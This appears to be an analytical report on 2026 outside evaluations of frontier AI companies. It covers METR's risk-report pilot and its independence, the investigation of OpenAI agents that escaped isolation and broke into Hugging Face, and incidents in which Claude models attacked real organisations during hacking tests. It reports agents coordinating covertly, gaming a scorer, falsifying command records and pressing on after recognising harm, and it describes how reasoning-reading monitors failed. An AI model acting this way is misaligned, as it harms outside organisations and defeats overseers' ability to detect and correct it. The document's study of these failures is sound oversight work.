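METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals, instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into reports on the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received access to each company's most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each company also gave METR confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which appeared in May. The companies received a draft a week before publication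 but had no right to approve it.

METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents often behaved deceptively or exceeded their instructions to finish a hard task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case where agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It expected larger and more durable rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

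A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI.

Anthropic's terms for METR's reviews of its risk reports were different from those of the pilot, and they changed again by November.

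| | Review of the R&D section, May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Acceleration assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | An unpublished supplement and answers to its questions | The companies' best internal models and confidential information | Scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews |
| What a company could do | Veto the review or redact it | Leave early, or withhold its own non-public information | Redact non-public information |
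| What companies removed | Nothing | Some supporting details | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR gained more control over its conclusions during 2026, but it could show readers less of the evidence. Anthropic had little reason to censor a review of an argument it had mostly published already, but by November METR was working with internal training metrics that would be useful to a competitor. Deeper access will probably keep limiting the evidence that evaluators can show, so a promise of access means little to the public without some agreement on what the evaluator may publish.

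### The weaknesses METR admitted

METR says that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account, and it lists the reasons.

Until it approved the release of its non-public information, any company could leave without METR telling anyone, even after seeing METR's private report about it. If a fifth company had joined, received an alarming report and left, the public would have read only about the other four. There is no sign that this happened, but the terms would have hidden it. METR could fix this by announcing the participants at the start, though fewer companies might then join.

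METR also told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it calls a "subjective judgment call". It says companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims. Those removals made the report less persuasive, and readers could not tell by how much.

METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor especially relevant, partly, it says, because it needs good relations with the companies. A careful editor might cut the same claims, but the need for good relations is a reason to cut only claims the companies would dislike. If METR kept flattering claims that were just as weak, the report as a whole would lean in the companies' favour.

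METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies in its report, whereas the Future of Life Institute uses such comparisons to embarrass companies that score badly. A company with poor monitoring could therefore avoid being singled out in METR's report, and customers and regulators got little help in deciding which company to worry about. METR may have had no choice, since Google might not have opened its records if it expected headlines ranking it below OpenAI.

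Few evaluators publish a list like this, and it makes the rest of the report easier to trust. It also shows that the companies influenced the report even though they had no right to approve it. METR anticipated their reactions when it designed the pilot and set a "relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions.

### Whether the pilot led to a second report

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but it does not appear to have published a second Frontier Risk Report by 5 December. Neither METR's home page nor its list of updates mentions one. The November assessment was confidential and detailed, but it covered only Anthropic. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using only public models.

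A second round may be under way. METR was also busy with other work, including an investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentions that Anthropic was preparing transcripts for METR as well. But a repeat would have been especially useful this autumn, because METR had warned in May that the risk would probably grow within months. If a company has declined to take part in a second round, the public may not find out.

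### Whether refusing payment is enough

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Amodei had named METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic can revoke all of its authority, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

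METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. Refusing a company's money does not remove such ties. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

The staffing complaint is fair too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have equipment and desks at Anthropic, a company with more than 5,000 staff. They can investigate the questions they choose, but they are too few to monitor the whole company.

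Gyges's argument works better against Amodei's comparison than against METR. METR's post *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says the group never meant to claim that it had audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. Anthropic's own standard for independence, that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, is harder to meet. METR easily meets the financial half, because with $71 million in new commitments it would survive if Anthropic ended all contact. But it could not have written its November assessment without Anthropic's records, which looks a lot like operational dependence.

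METR's conduct gives some reason for confidence. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, and pointed out the miscounted survey answer. Anthropic still gave METR far more access from August. If Anthropic had wanted a reviewer that would not criticize it, it would probably have chosen a different one by then. METR remained critical after getting the extra access, and in November it found it plausible that the July models had crossed a warning threshold.

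On the other hand, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict on risk in October 2025 and again in March, May and November 2026. METR may have been right each time, and no catastrophe has suggested otherwise. But those reviews cannot show what would happen if METR decided the risk was high. Until late 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed such a review. It could still refuse to let METR see the next set of records, and METR's staff must know that when they decide how hard to challenge the company.

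Refusing payment therefore removes one conflict of interest but leaves another that may be just as strong, which is METR's dependence on the companies for access. Companies have a reason not to expel METR, because doing so straight after a critical report would look terrible. That protects METR best when the public is paying attention. A company could more easily answer questions slowly, let an agreement expire, or decline individual requests, as Anthropic was entitled to do during the November assessment.

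A company that wanted to share less with METR could also cite METR's own security as an excuse. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used for public models, and they later probed its systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic could reduce METR's dependence by letting someone other than its management choose the reviewer and guarantee access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is one candidate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust has the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. This would be only a partial solution, because Anthropic has some say in choosing the trustees, but METR could then publish an unwelcome finding without relying on the goodwill of the managers it had criticised.

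## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, METR staff investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, whereas METR's reviews at Anthropic mostly examined arguments about what might go wrong. OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' messages to each other and the reasoning they wrote as they worked. OpenAI also set the dates the researchers could study, agreed on their questions with them in advance and could cut non-public information from their report.

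### The break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but some found a way to exchange messages, got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI later disclosed that the incident had also compromised credentials on four other platforms.

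Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it that week. OpenAI discovered its agents' role at least a week after their first suspicious behaviour, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

A week after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged reporters' questions and said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and said that its Safety and Security Committee, which the 2025 settlement had kept under the nonprofit, would oversee the review. The policy group ARI announced in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders had asked the administration to open an independent investigation.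 OpenAI said it would work with METR.

### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, accepted the terms of their investigation on 29 July and set them out in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt was working under contract to METR, so neither nonprofit was checking the other, although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described them as separate independent firms. METR took no payment, as usual, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

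The investigators could answer seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the bad behaviour. It could have shifted some of the blame from OpenAI to the benchmark's developers, but it was a reasonable question, and the answer explained a lot.

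Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The team also could not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The team could therefore describe what the agents had done, but not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

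OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. But OpenAI had already said in a presentation at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. It had also said that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth but could not use the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, made up most or all of the rest. OpenAI had cut off access to the internal model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the agents had done but could not run experiments, such as giving the model only solvable tasks to see whether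 it still tried to cheat.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice in August, for six days in total, after they pointed out gaps in their data. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so they could not show how many agents had stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

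The team also checked the new set for gaps by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the agents that had written them. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The extra visits prevented at least one embarrassing mistake. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned it was the name of an agent that had been organising much of the work.

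### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The investigators' most important contribution was their account of why the agents broke in. Wijk and colleagues found that stealing answers to the test was not the main aim, because by then the agents already had a way to produce them. OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute similarly wrote on X that the model "wanted to do well on an exam", as quoted by Common Dreams.

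In each ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's developers did not intend any task to be impossible, but an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up the message board, they worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

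The agents kept going because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to fool this scorer, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. But OpenAI was not using one. According to the investigators, any agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the flag it had generated.

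If the agents had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could prevent a repeat by hiding them better. But an agent that is trying to defeat the scorer may respond to a stricter test with more elaborate cheating. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them and try to swap it. Cotra called relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will soon be better at escaping.

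The evidence for this motive is good but incomplete. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the reason agents gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. Other stated reasons were to find solutions to particular tasks, or to get passwords and computing resources to share. But a model's written reasoning may leave out some of its aims, as METR had argued when reviewing Anthropic's first risk report.

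The agents also cooperated more than OpenAI might have expected, given that it had tried to keep them apart. While one long-running agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. More than 90% of the agents on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in the attack, even though their reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task.

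One researcher suggested a cause: OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in some situations. This was outside the investigation's scope. That was a serious omission, because OpenAI can change how it trains its models, and outsiders would want to know whether it needed to.

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false records of what an agent had done. The agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer, and Greenblatt writes that deceiving people rarely seemed to be their goal. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description.

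The investigators' timeline also raises questions about OpenAI's conduct. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to a shared internal system, where agents were already leaving each other messages. Their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some tests and replaced the system, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging messages again. The investigators had also agreed not to address whether OpenAI should have waited longer.

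The investigators also could not explain why the attack faded. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### The AI that read the evidence

Semafor compares the length of the transcripts to about 10,000 novels, too much for three investigators to read in six days, so they used AI agents to do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack.

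They published a frank account of the problems this caused. The AI made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis that often failed to highlight the most important findings. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. Semafor reports that in one case it did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious.

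Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, particularly since it was reading transcripts full of agents working together to break the rules. Cotra told Axios that they did not think it had, but had no way to confirm this.

This weakens some findings more than others. The team counted and sorted messages mainly with text searches, which depend little on the model's judgment. The team's descriptions of individual agents' motives and behaviour depend on that judgment much more. Running another developer's model over a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have refused to let a competitor's model process its own models' raw reasoning.

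### Whether it was independent

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI cited intellectual property in allowing them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning, although their private report to the company had contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used the main model.

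The report begins with a statement that OpenAI made no other redactions that mattered to the conclusions. That is more than many outside assessments offer, but readers have to trust the investigators' view of what mattered.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. The company could use their findings in its own report, which came out the same day, 26 August. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. A reader who saw the two reports together could easily have assumed that the investigators had vouched for both.

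Critics argued that nobody in another industry would call this an independent investigation. OpenAI could cut what it disliked, refuse access after the next incident and stop supplying free credits, and still tell the public that outsiders had investigated. In a letter on 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) accused OpenAI of "taking steps to limit independent accountability" and asked whether it had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

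The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, thought the exercise had set an "excellent precedent". They praised OpenAI for bringing them in while its own investigation was under way, answering their questions and sharing more data when they asked. But they admitted in a footnote that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had affected some decisions in "the drafting, editing and redaction process", though they say they stand by their conclusions.

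The critics have the stronger argument about whether the investigation was "independent", since OpenAI controlled both access and redaction. But that does not mean the findings are wrong. The investigators changed the public explanation of the agents' motives and published a timeline that reflects poorly on OpenAI. The terms seem to have restricted which questions they could ask more than they distorted the answers. The footnote is still troubling, because readers can't tell what the investigators softened or left out.

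### The comparison with an air-accident inquiry

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, is a useful comparison because it also depends on technical evidence from companies that may be at fault.

| | NTSB investigation | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Can subpoena documents and witnesses | Could only make requests |
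| Control of evidence | Takes custody of wreckage and flight recorders | OpenAI held the data and supplied copies |
| Scope | Looks for the probable cause, including mistakes by companies and regulators | Seven agreed questions about the agents |
| Publication | Decides what to publish, within legal limits | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

Some of the differences from an NTSB investigation are smaller than they look. Airlines and manufacturers supply experts to NTSB investigations because they know the aircraft best, just as OpenAI's researchers helped to explain its data. The NTSB also keeps some evidence secret. It cannot legally release cockpit audio, and in May 2026 it temporarily withdrew public documents from thousands of investigations after people used AI to reconstruct a recording from published images, according to WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings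 private*.

An investigator can keep a company's secrets and still be independent, as long as the company doesn't decide what to hide. OpenAI may have had good reasons to protect details of its training methods, but a public body could have read those details, decided whether they helped to explain the break-in, and published that conclusion without revealing the methods.

Control of the evidence may matter even more in AI investigations than in aircraft investigations. The agents were trying to falsify their records, and automatic resets had erased parts of many transcripts. An accident board would also have wanted OpenAI to lock away the main model, but would have insisted on access to test it.

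The NTSB cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations, so an AI equivalent would not need the power to punish companies. American law stops people from using the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by cooperating. A similar rule might ease the investigators' worry that a harsh report would make developers less willing to share information. But victims of an AI incident might need the investigators' conclusions to win compensation.

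Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, proposed a federal body of this kind in an article reported by Common Dreams. They wanted it to be able to demand documents and testimony, to have staff who could examine AI systems, and to be free to work with groups such as METR. They agreed that the Hugging Face breach was less severe than a plane crash, but called it "a serious and costly attack" and expected worse. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the breach had needed OpenAI's consent.

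State attorneys general have since used subpoenas to get around that obstacle. But Arnold and Llerena argued that no government agency has both the job of investigating such incidents and the technical skill to do it. A prosecutor looks for violations of the law and may have no reason to find out how a model learned to cheat. An accident board also needs to be told about accidents, and SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report this one.

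METR had made its own proposal on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour by their agents and to have independent researchers lead, or closely review, investigations of the worst cases. Those researchers would look for the root cause, including the training that encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would work.

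METR said that such an investigation would need access to:

- every model involved, so that researchers could try to reproduce the behaviour;
- complete transcripts or the test environments;
- staff, for interviews;
- training data, to find out how often similar behaviour had occurred.

OpenAI provided most of the transcripts and the interviews. It did not provide the main model, and questions about training were out of scope. METR had accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was a good example of the narrower kind.

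### What followed

Pressure for more information grew after the two reports. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to list every case in which its agents had escaped and acted without authorisation, and to explain how it had missed nearly 20,000 covert messages that agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If that is true, the narrow range of dates left out an important part of what happened.

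Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that Senator Josh Hawley was opening his own investigation. Hawley complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its report, and called the company "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. OpenAI's own account prompted this investigation, so the senators' interest did not come only from METR's work.

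METR's staff supplied much of the evidence that lawmakers heard. The Next Web reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Cotra would brief senators on 16 September, with Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to Hawley's subcommittee. In the written version, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter said that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done.

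According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Painter told the senators that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of the agents' more ambitious plan to cheat. He said the test involved about 10,000 agents, while the August report refers to tens of thousands. It is unclear why the figures differ.

Sam Altman, the person best placed to answer for OpenAI's safeguards, declined an invitation to appear. The senators therefore heard about OpenAI's agents from METR, which had agreed not to investigate those safeguards. Congress can subpoena witnesses, but Liu mentions only an invitation.

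Much of the hearing was about who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. Hawley thought the developer should, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that existing laws on negligence and defective products might apply, but that criminal laws often require proof of human intent. He suggested strict liability, which does not require victims to prove fault, when agents cause deaths, injuries or damage to critical infrastructure. Senator Andy Kim worried that many incidents might never become public.

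The day before the hearing, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", but acknowledged that the breach was serious. If the case goes ahead, the group's lawyers could demand documents that METR had no power to obtain.

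Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the hearing about AI reasoning that people cannot fully understand, which could make the next investigation harder. Researchers had already seen such reasoning, partly not in English, in an OpenAI model the previous year. Wijk and colleagues had relied on reading the agents' reasoning, and even they had to mark some passages whose meaning they were unsure of. Hobbhahn said another model could perhaps learn to translate such reasoning, but he considered this "a very brittle solution".

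METR has since revisited two subjects from the August investigation. On 6 October it argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as critical security systems, because agents had begun to cover up their misbehaviour. In the October exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood staff found several new weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring, one of the safeguards that the August investigation did not cover. But METR's list of publications up to early November includes no root-cause investigation of the break-in.

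## Evaluation companies and Anthropic's test incidents

METR took no payment for investigating OpenAI's agents, but other outside assessors sell their services to the developers whose models they test. One of them, the security company Irregular, built the tests during which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026. Irregular, Anthropic and the models were all at fault, and the two companies had reasons to talk about some of these faults more than others.

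### How Irregular earns its money

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is a private company with investors to repay. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), announced an $80 million funding round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as developers that use Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* also mentions work with the UK government and "millions in annual revenue". Because there are few frontier developers, losing one as a customer could cost Irregular a large part of its income.

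Irregular builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get in attacking them. Before a release, it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison.

The public mostly learns evaluation results from the customer. OpenAI, for example, cited Irregular's evaluations in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. It is unclear who owns the results under Irregular's contracts, or whether Irregular could publish results that a customer wanted to keep private.

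Apollo Research also tests models before release and depends on developers for access. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, still testified at the Senate hearing on OpenAI's agents. It is unclear how much developers pay Apollo or how much they control what it publishes about their models.

### Four incidents

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and by the next day had found three incidents affecting three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, names Irregular as the partner whose test environments were involved, which Irregular has confirmed.

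In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. It had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as developers usually do when measuring a model's full ability.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. It dated from January, three months before the earliest of the others.

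| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
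| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Decided it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Eventually realised the systems were real and stopped |

In August, while collecting material for METR to examine, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that its July search had missed. They contained the fourth incident. Preparing for an outside investigation had therefore improved the public record before METR published anything.

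Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to read, and Anthropic found no further incidents as serious as the first four. This search was much more thorough than July's, but it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude.

### The faulty set-up

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, attributes the clash of names in the Opus 4.7 test to "human oversight". The company's staff usually check that an invented company does not exist, but this time they missed a little-known website. The open internet connection was the more serious mistake, because the model could not have reached the real company from a sealed environment.

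Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had checked that the environment was sealed. It accepted some of the blame in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), admitting that it had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the company had corrected the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Irregular deserves credit for the quick repair, but the January incident shows that at least one of its tests had been open to the internet six months earlier.

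Irregular also wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the public disclosures did not describe materially separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, in which each of the three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. He is right, and the distinction matters to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

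Irregular's best argument is that some hacking tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, but this does not excuse tests in which the developer had told the model it was offline. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said that preventing such access was a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matt Fredrikson, who runs the rival testing company Gray Swan, was more sympathetic and thought the industry probably needed new best practices. Irregular has reportedly cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them.

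### The models' conduct

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and its test. Anthropic attributed the attacks on real systems to the models' belief that the systems were simulated, which their written reasoning often stated.

By September, Anthropic had come to regret drawing firm conclusions about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written.

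Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic judged that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless about the consequences.

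In July, Anthropic had cited the internal research model's decision to stop its attack as a reason for "cautious optimism". But the model continued the attack in most of the researchers' reruns of the incident, so Anthropic now thinks the original outcome may have been luck.

Anthropic also built a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so these figures may not predict what they would do to real systems.

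One likely cause was a decision Anthropic made during training. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and believes it probably made the model's behaviour worse. Properly sealing the test would have protected the three organisations without correcting that behaviour.

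### Why nobody noticed

Neither Irregular nor the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic admitted that its monitoring had missed "third-party evaluations above all". It generally ran automated checks on only a sample of transcripts, after the tests had finished.

Anthropic's July search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Random sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance.

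Reading every transcript might not have been enough. When Anthropic tried its existing monitoring system on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the system to treat the targets as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. This result matters well beyond hacking tests because many safety plans rely on monitors that read a model's reasoning.

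Irregular points out that nearly everything looks suspicious in a hacking test, and that the models usually strayed outside the simulation only after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec was unimpressed and told The Record that this was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Developers who want results within two or three days also share some responsibility. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each, so that deadline would leave little time for anyone to read them.

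### Which failure each company stressed

Anthropic first blamed a badly configured test. That explanation suited the company, which sells Claude, because it was less damaging than saying the model was willing to attack strangers. But Anthropic also said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI also blamed a misconfigured environment after one of its models attacked a real website in a test run by Irregular.

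Irregular had reason to present the affair as one modest error, and no commercial reason to criticise its customers' models. It wrote that the name-clash incident revealed nothing "particularly notable" about any model's capabilities or behaviour. Within weeks, Anthropic had criticised its own model more severely, rating the same incident as showing insufficient concern about real-world harm.

Anthropic's September account is easier to believe than its July one because it is less flattering and rests on experiments. Anthropic also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. But the September account also helped Anthropic by supporting its case for slowing AI development, which Amodei made in an essay three days later, and by suggesting that the company's newer models behave better.

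None of the companies gained from drawing attention to the delay. In July, Anthropic emphasised that it, unlike OpenAI, had found the incidents through a "proactive review". But it began that review only because of OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after the earliest incident it then knew of.

### The agreement with METR

By 9 September Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with METR's staff. These terms are broader than OpenAI's, which limited METR to a fixed period and seven questions. In July, Anthropic also planned to let METR run the models involved, but did not mention this when it summarised the signed agreement.

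The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary, but the terms let Anthropic refuse an extension.

Anthropic's summary also leaves out who can redact METR's findings or stop their publication. Under its other agreements with METR, Anthropic had a veto over the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but not over METR's November assessment. If the October terms apply to the incident investigation, Anthropic could suppress an unwelcome conclusion.

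The eight-week agreement, counted from 9 September, would have ended in early November. In late November, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents, and there has been no sign of one since. It is unclear whether the two sides extended the agreement. Until METR publishes something, the public account of why Claude attacked these organisations comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

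### Whether paid evaluators can be critics

Irregular's handling of the incidents supports the view that a company cannot publicly criticise the customers who pay it. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that four developers, including Meta and Google, knew by the end of July.

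On 7 August, an Irregular spokesperson declined to say whether the problem had affected customers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Later that month, Irregular wrote that it had waited to publish its account until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. Google's involvement did not become public until September, so anyone who took that statement at face value would have thought only those three customers were affected.

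Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and customers would not share unreleased models with a tester that talked freely about them. But Irregular could have given the total number of incidents without naming anyone. Woodward complained that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the company's account.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was more open about a similar failure. In August it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute named the models involved, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review. Public funding did not prevent the failure, but the institute had no paying customers to protect when it explained what had happened.

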